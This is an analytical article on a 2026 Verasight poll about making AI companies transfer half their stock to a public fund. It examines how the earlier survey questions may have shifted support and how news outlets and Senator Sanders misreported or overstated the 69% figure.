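If respondents saw the questions in the order Verasight published them, they gave as many as 45 answers, most of them about AI, before they reached the question on the stock transfer. Someone who first saw the proposal in a headline would not have had all those topics in mind.

| Question | Subject | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | AI tools people know and use | 24% never use them |
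| 5 | Nine statements about AI | 72% expect fewer job opportunities; 47% are excited about what AI brings to their lives |
| 6 | Anxiety about AI in six areas | 49% have some or a great deal of anxiety about jobs |
| 7 | Excitement about AI's benefits in six areas | 61% are somewhat or very excited about scientific research |
| 8 | Three regulations | 81% to 89% support each one |
| 9 | Six dangers | 87% are somewhat or very concerned about job loss |
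| 10 | Why AI companies propose regulations | 43% say mainly to benefit themselves; 9% say mainly to protect the public |
| 11 | Trust in the government or Anthropic to judge a model's safety | 30% government; 14% Anthropic |
| 12 | Who should have the final say on safety | 49% government; 15% companies |
| 13 | Personal finances compared with a year ago | 30% worse off; 25% better off |
| 14 | Effect of seven things on those finances | AI companies: 25% worse, 12% better, 63% no impact |
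| 15–16 | The stock transfer, in its two versions | 64% and 69% support |

The first half of the list is fairly balanced. Question 5 mixes favorable and unfavorable statements, question 6 lists six areas of anxiety, and question 7 lists six areas of excitement. After that, respondents' only prompt to think about AI's benefits was the chance to say that AI companies had improved their finances.

### How earlier questions change later answers

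*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an opinion question into four steps. People work out what the question is about, recall some relevant beliefs, combine them into a judgment and pick an answer. Earlier questions can affect every step, especially recall, because people in a hurry use whatever comes to mind first, which is often something they have just been thinking about.

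One of their experiments asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% of people favored it. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did, apparently because they took it for an anti-inflation bill. More than half of each group said they didn't know. Among people who took a side, support rose from 33% to 61%.

The stock question leaves less room for that kind of guessing because it describes what the legislation would do. When Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about another unfamiliar issue in clearer wording, the block of earlier questions no longer had an effect.

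But people can understand a question and still answer it differently depending on what they have just been thinking about. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* gives an example from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Some people rated their confidence in major companies after answering questions about alienation, including whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, while others rated the companies first. Among those who agreed that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, 11.9% had a great deal of confidence in major companies if the alienation questions came first, compared with 22.6% if they came later. Among those who disagreed, the order made almost no difference (38.9% and 39.2%). So the alienation questions seem to have brought a grievance to mind only for people who already held it.

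Earlier questions can also set a standard of comparison. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had just answered a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Answering that question first apparently made people feel they should treat both sides' reporters the same way.

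A comparison can also make something look worse. In 1979, 61% of Americans said a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, but only 48% said so if they had just been asked about abortion in cases of a likely serious birth defect. The usual explanation is that not wanting more children seems a weaker reason by comparison. That explanation may be incomplete, because Stark and colleagues found the same effect in three Scandinavian countries where people considered the two reasons equally good.

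### What could have raised support

Jobs came up in questions 5, 6 and 9. Someone who expects AI to take jobs might see a publicly owned fund as compensation. Evidence is mixed on whether such fears change people's views on policy. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarizes three experiments by Baobao Zhang, in which making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment in which fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. The stock transfer is closer to redistribution than to job training, so the second result is probably more relevant.

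Many respondents were probably already worried about AI's effect on jobs before they saw these questions. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about what AI will do to the labor market. They also found that people knew little about AI, which would make their opinions on a specific policy easier to sway.

Question 10 may have done more to turn people against the companies. One of its answer choices described them as "shaping regulations in ways that favor established players and block competition". Respondents who chose a different answer had probably read that accusation too, though they could also read that the companies were genuinely trying to prevent harm. Respondents had also just considered government authority over AI companies, which a mandatory stock transfer would extend. In question 8, 81%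 supported letting the federal government block a risky AI system, and in question 12 far more people gave the final say to the government than to the companies.

Questions 13 and 14 came last, so they were freshest in people's minds. The abstract of *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* reports that earlier questions had especially strong effects when they formed a block immediately before the question being studied. Question 14 was such a block. Its first item was about President Trump's policies, which 58% said had made their finances worse.

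Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* shows how reminding people of an unpopular president can affect their answers to later questions. In December 2008, 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% of those who had just rated George W. Bush's performance. If question 14 similarly left Verasight's respondents feeling that powerful people had cost them money, a plan to give the public half of a rich industry could have looked more attractive.

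The age results fit this explanation but don't show that the question order mattered. Among people under 30, 53% thought the companies' regulatory proposals mainly served the companies, and 30% said AI companies had worsened their personal finances. Among people 65 and over, the figures were 39% and 20%. Young adults were also the most supportive of the unnamed stock proposal, but people who distrust AI companies would presumably be more willing to take their stock even without the earlier questions.

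### What could have lowered support

Question 7 asked about some of the best things AI might do. In response, 61% were excited about scientific research, 57% about health care and 50% about productivity at work. Someone who had just imagined new medical treatments might hesitate to support taking half the stock of the companies developing them. Question 9 gave people another possible reason to object, because it asked about the United States falling behind China in AI, and 65% were at least somewhat concerned.

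These thoughts had time to fade, because respondents gave 20 more answers between question 7 and the stock question. Smith reports that some order effects survive many unrelated questions, but that a combined analysis of several experiments found that intervening questions weaken them. The anxiety in question 6 should have faded as well.

The 63% who said AI companies had not affected their finances gave that answer much closer to the stock question. This might have made them less likely to think the companies owed the public anything. The stock question included no other reason for the transfer, such as the bill's claim that AI's value comes from the public's work.

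The regulations in question 8 could also have made the transfer look extreme, since publishing test results is a modest demand next to giving up half of a company. Tourangeau and Rasinski also suggest that people who have given several answers on one side sometimes switch sides to appear moderate, especially when the next proposal is less popular. More than 80% of Verasight's respondents had supported each regulation, so many had given several answers on one side. This pressure was probably weak because the survey was online and respondents had no interviewer to impress.

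Even the direction of such effects is hard to predict. In one of Tourangeau and Rasinski's studies, questions about the government's responsibility for services such as hospitals and roads reduced support for welfare spending. In later experiments that Smith reanalyzed, support for welfare spending was 10 to 26 points higher after questions about government responsibility than after questions about economic individualism. The individualism questions could have caused part of that gap by lowering support, but the two results still point in opposite directions.

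### How large the effect might be

Most questions in most surveys seem to be unaffected by question order. Smith searched one large survey for accidental order effects. Based on those results and Schuman and Presser's earlier search of another survey, Smith estimated that such effects occur in about one question in 40 to 60. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) found small effects in a survey on Facebook, where about 10% of possible question pairs showed any influence of one question on the next.

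Smith thinks the estimate of one in 40 to 60 is too low because those surveys rarely changed the order of closely related questions. Researchers who deliberately vary the order of related questions find effects much more often. *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys* (Tourangeau, Singer and Presser, 2003) reports five order experiments in each of two surveys about privacy, and four of the five produced significant effects in both. These experiments are the more relevant comparison because the stock question followed a long series of questions about AI.

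Stark and colleagues repeated two classic question-order experiments online with Americans in 2014 and 2015. The differences ranged from 5 to 10 points, and the smallest of the abortion results narrowly missed statistical significance. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect larger effects on unfamiliar issues and among people with mixed feelings. Both conditions probably applied here, since 68% of respondents to the unnamed version chose one of the two "somewhat" answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski also suggest that the effects may be smaller when people fill in the questionnaire themselves, as they did for Verasight.

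Opposing effects would partly cancel out. Suppose question 14 raised support by 20 points among the 25% who said AI companies had worsened their finances, and lowered it by 5 points among the 63% who saw no impact. With these hypothetical changes of 20 and 5 points, overall support would rise by only about 2 points (0.25 × 20 − 0.63 × 5).

On balance, the earlier questions probably raised support slightly, because the material closest to the stock question was mostly unfavorable to the companies. If they added 5 points, support without them would have been 64% in the unnamed version and 59% in the Sanders version. They would have had to add about 19 points to create the unnamed version's majority, nearly twice the largest effect in Stark's American replications.

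### What the published questionnaire leaves out

This assumes that respondents saw the questions in the published order, which Verasight doesn't confirm. Its report explains who was eligible for questions 2 and 3 and how the sample was split between the two stock questions, but not whether any questions appeared in random order. The published numbering can't exactly match what each respondent saw, because it lists the Sanders version as question 15 and the unnamed version as question 16, and nobody saw both.

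Randomizing the order of items within a list would have led some people to rate AI companies last in question 14, just before the stock question, and others to rate them first. Pew Research Center points out that randomizing spreads the influence of earlier items around but does not remove it.

Some of the text that respondents saw also seems to be missing. Question 11 asks whom respondents trust more to judge "whether the model is safe", but nothing before it identifies the model. One of the answers is that the respondent isn't familiar enough with "the situation", which is also unexplained.

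Verasight almost certainly meant the dispute between Anthropic and the government. Its own article about the survey opens with that dispute. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the White House issued a directive on June 12 banning foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic paused access for everyone. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, call the government's move unprecedented. The dispute was ongoing when Verasight interviewed people on June 18 and 19, and Fortune (2026) reported on June 27 that Anthropic had won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5.

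The most likely explanation is that respondents read an introduction that Verasight left out when it published the results. Verasight did cut question text from a later page about the same survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which prints question 10 without its first sentence and shortens the stock question to "Do you support or oppose this proposal?"

The missing words could matter because they came only a few questions before the one on the stock transfer. An introduction about a dangerous model and a government stepping in to protect the public would have made public control of AI companies more appealing. One about the White House shutting down a private company's product could have made it less appealing, particularly to Democrats.

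Verasight's experiment with Sanders's name can't show how the earlier questions affected answers, because both groups were asked the same ones. But those questions could have widened the gap between the two versions. Question 14 asked about Trump, congressional Democrats and congressional Republicans, which may have made respondents think in partisan terms just before half of them read Sanders's name.

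To measure the effect of the order, Verasight could have put the stock question first for a random half of the sample. With about 845 people in each half and the survey's design effect of 1.38, the smallest difference it would have had an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.665 × 0.335 × 1.38 / 845),

or about 7.5 points. That would have been enough to catch a large order effect but not one of 2 or 3 points. Moving the question would also have changed what came after it. In the published order, only the ratings of eight types of companies follow the stock question, so people rated AI companies just after reading a proposal to take half of their stock.

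## How the 69% was reported

Verasight described the stock question accurately in its June 29 article. It kept the question's main terms, explained that it had randomly assigned respondents to two versions, and gave the total for each. But in the heading, it attributed the 69% to "Americans" in general, and in the source line it listed all 1,690 respondents and a margin of error of 2.8 points. Verasight did not state in the article that only about half of those respondents saw the version that produced the 69%.

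A press release then advertised "staggering public support" for regulation and stock transfers, judging by its web address, which Landymore (2026) links to in *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*. This language is stronger than the article's. Verasight published a data page on July 13 that lists Verasight as the survey's sponsor, which makes it almost certain that no outside client paid for it.

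CNBC ran its story on Sunday, July 12. The story's web address includes the words "majority of us workers support ai fund amid tech layoffs", so CNBC was probably the first to describe the respondents as workers and to connect the result with layoffs. Other outlets followed within days, and several cited CNBC.

At least two of these outlets don't seem to have checked the questionnaire. Human Resources Director's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* and TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors* both reported 89% support for publishing the results of "all internal safety testing". Verasight asked only about tests of companies' most powerful AI systems, and its question didn't contain the word "internal". The two outlets probably took the phrase from the same press release or news story.

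### Changes to the wording

Several outlets changed "require" to "forcing". This describes the plan fairly, because a law that requires companies to hand over stock does force them to do it, but readers can mistake it for the survey's wording. The Next Web (TNW) made this mistake in *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*, which used "forcing" in its own account of the poll. TNW then criticized the poll for using the word "forced", which was not in Verasight's question, and argued that people would respond differently to a question that set out the trade-offs.

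TNW was right that the question left out the trade-offs. But "forced" would probably have lowered support, because it puts more emphasis on the companies having no choice. Some people who are angry at AI companies might prefer the harsher word, and no one has tested that wording on this proposal.

Landymore's headline for the technology site Futurism used "seizing", and Al Bawaba's headline, *Americans looking to seize wealth from AI industry* (2026), was nearly identical. "Seizing" describes the bill less accurately than "forcing" because it suggests the government would take existing shares from their owners, whereas the bill would make companies issue new ones. In Gallup's 2009 experiment, support for bank takeovers was 17 points lower when the question used the word "nationalizing", so there is little reason to assume 69% would also have supported a seizure.

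Most of the coverage replaced "a fund owned by the American public" with "sovereign wealth fund". The term is correct for the bill, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office uses it, but it is slightly misleading as a description of what respondents supported, since they never saw it. Journalists had some excuse, because Verasight's chief executive, Benjamin Leff, also spoke of "sovereign funds" when discussing the result with CNBC.

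Some outlets described the fund as belonging to the state, which changes the meaning. TechRadar's headline referred to a "state-owned investment fund". Stenlund (2026), in *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier*, told Swedish readers that most Americans want the state to take control of a large part of the AI industry's value. Both descriptions are consistent with the bill, because a federal commission would run the fund. But the survey question didn't mention the government, and in a CNBC poll that month only 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of a US company.

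Patrick Schena, a Tufts University professor who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, changed the question the most. His article, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026), was written for The Conversation and republished by Fortune. It opens by asking whether the US government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. It defines such a fund as "a government-run fund that invests surplus state revenues" for savings and stability, then reports that about seven in ten Americans "who were asked this question" in June said the government should.

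Verasight didn't ask anyone that question. Schena may have added the definition only to help readers, but its placement suggests that respondents had read and accepted it. Including it in the question would probably have lowered support by making clear that the government would run the fund. It would also have confused people, since this fund would start with company stock, not surplus revenue. The closest test is the February 2025 poll, where 36% favored a fund after reading a question that defined the term and specified that the federal government would own the fund.

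TNW, Human Resources Director and Gizmodo made a smaller change, narrowing "artificial intelligence companies" to the biggest ones. That limit is in the bill but not in the survey question. Support for a plan limited to large companies would probably have been at least as high, so this change doesn't exaggerate the result.

### Changes to who answered

Landymore attributed the 69% to "US employees" in the same sentence that mentioned a survey of 1,700 adults. Human Resources Director reported "widespread support from employees" but later in the article correctly described the sample as American adults. Cawley's (2026) headline, *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, attributed the support to employees.

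The survey was open to any adult living in the United States, where roughly four in ten adults don't have a job. Verasight published no results by employment status, so nobody outside the company knows what share of employees supported the transfer. It was probably close to 69%, since leaving out everyone aged 65 and over raises average support for the unnamed version to only about 71%. The bigger problem with "employees" is that it makes the result look like the opinion of people whose jobs are at risk, when many respondents were retired.

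Most outlets also presented the 69% as the result among all 1,690 respondents, although only 849 had seen that version. The figure for the whole sample is about 66.5%, and the 69% has a wider margin of error than the 2.8 points Verasight gives for the full survey. Neither difference is large enough to change the finding of a majority. A reporter working from Verasight's article couldn't have known the size of each half, though the full report gives those numbers.

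Describing the result as a trend is more misleading. One TechRadar headline referred to a "surge in support", Cawley's headline on the same site used the phrase "more and more", and TNW wrote that an idea that sounded radical a year ago had become a majority position. Showing a rise takes at least two measurements, but all three articles relied on Verasight's survey, which asked the question only once, less than three weeks after Sanders first published the plan. The survey can't show whether support for public ownership has grown, though it may well have, because voters have become more wary of Big Tech since 2019.

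TNW went further still, concluding that the only question left is what form the public's claim on AI's gains will take. To support that conclusion, a survey would have to offer people several forms of claim, along with the option of no claim. Verasight asked people whether they were for or against one plan.

### Sanders's use of the figure

On Monday, July 13, Sanders shared CNBC's story on X and wrote that "69% of Americans support my bill to give the public a 50% ownership stake". The post appears in Webull's *Bernie Sanders Says 69% of Americans Back His Plan for Public Ownership*, a story by the financial news service Benzinga.

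The 69% is the level of support among respondents whose question did not say the bill was his. Among those who read his name, support was 64%, so 64% is the right figure for a claim about "my bill".

Sanders could reply that the policy is the same in both versions, and that leaving out the sponsor measures opinion of it more cleanly. That would be a good defense of a post saying that 69% support public ownership of half of the AI companies' stock, but a weaker defense of one that puts his name back in. Voters will nearly always hear about the plan as Sanders's, so the 64% is a better guide to how they would react to it in a political debate.

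The exaggeration is modest, since the two figures are 5 points apart and both are well above half. The choice of figure matters much more for Republicans, whose support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it. Someone who saw only the post could easily assume that most Republicans support a bill they know is Sanders's, but Verasight's results don't show that.

The Benzinga story, TNW and Schena repeated the 69% without mentioning the second version. Gizmodo, InvestmentNews, Human Resources Director and TechRadar gave both the 69% and the 64%. Gizmodo printed the Sanders version of the question in full, including the words "require" and "a fund owned by the American public". InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) stayed close to the original wording, with "requiring" and "a public fund", but called Sanders a Democrat,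 though he is an independent.

Three of the four read too much into the small drop. TechRadar took it as evidence of a "bi-partisan desire" to redistribute AI wealth, InvestmentNews saw appeal beyond any one politician or affiliation, and Human Resources Director wrote that support "barely wavered". A small change in the total doesn't show what happened within each party. None of the four reported the Republican figures, although Verasight's article gave them.

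### Leff's explanation of the support

Leff told CNBC that the public sees AI sovereign funds as a way to return "the gains from the AI industry" to society, a comment Landymore also quoted. TNW paraphrased it and said the framing "is doing a lot of work". The skepticism is justified, because Verasight did not ask people in the survey why they supported or opposed the transfer.

In its closest questions, Verasight asked whether AI companies had made respondents' finances better or worse, and whether those companies do more good than harm. It didn't ask who should receive the industry's profits. A person could support the transfer in the hope of a yearly payment, which would fit Leff's account. Another might want the public to have a say over dangerous technology, or might dislike the companies and like the idea of them losing half their stock.

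Leff's reading is still plausible. In the question's wording, the public would own the fund, which suggests that people would share in the gains. A dividend funded by taxing AI companies was also the most popular idea in Verasight's early-June survey, though the people who chose it weren't explaining a view on the stock transfer.

In a second statement, quoted by Human Resources Director, Leff described "an undeniable desire among Americans of both parties" for oversight, transparency and a share in AI's economic benefits. The survey supports the claim about oversight and transparency, since at least 80% of Democrats and of Republicans backed each of the three regulations in it. The only evidence for the claim about economic benefits is the stock question, on which Republicans were about evenly split once they knew whose proposal it was.

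TNW offered a different explanation, that layoffs had changed the public mood. It noted that technology companies made almost one in three US layoffs between January and June 2026. The survey's results by age are some evidence of a link with jobs. Among people under 30, 59% had some or a great deal of anxiety about AI's effect on employment and job security, and the share fell with each older group, to 39% among people 65 and over. Support for the unnamed proposal also fell with each older group.

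But the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities was 71% or 72% in every age group, so a general belief that jobs will disappear can't explain why young adults were more supportive of the transfer. Anxiety about employment might explain it, although young and old also differ in politics, savings and how much stock they own. Verasight could look into this with its existing data by comparing support among anxious and unanxious people of the same age and party.

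Testing Leff's explanation would take new questions. Verasight could randomly divide respondents into three groups, telling one that the fund would pay money to every American, another that it would give the public votes on how the companies are run, and the third neither. This would be better than asking supporters for their main reason, because people are often poor judges of why they hold an opinion. If the promise of payments raised support well above the level in the third group and the promise of votes did not, that would be some evidence for Leff's explanation.
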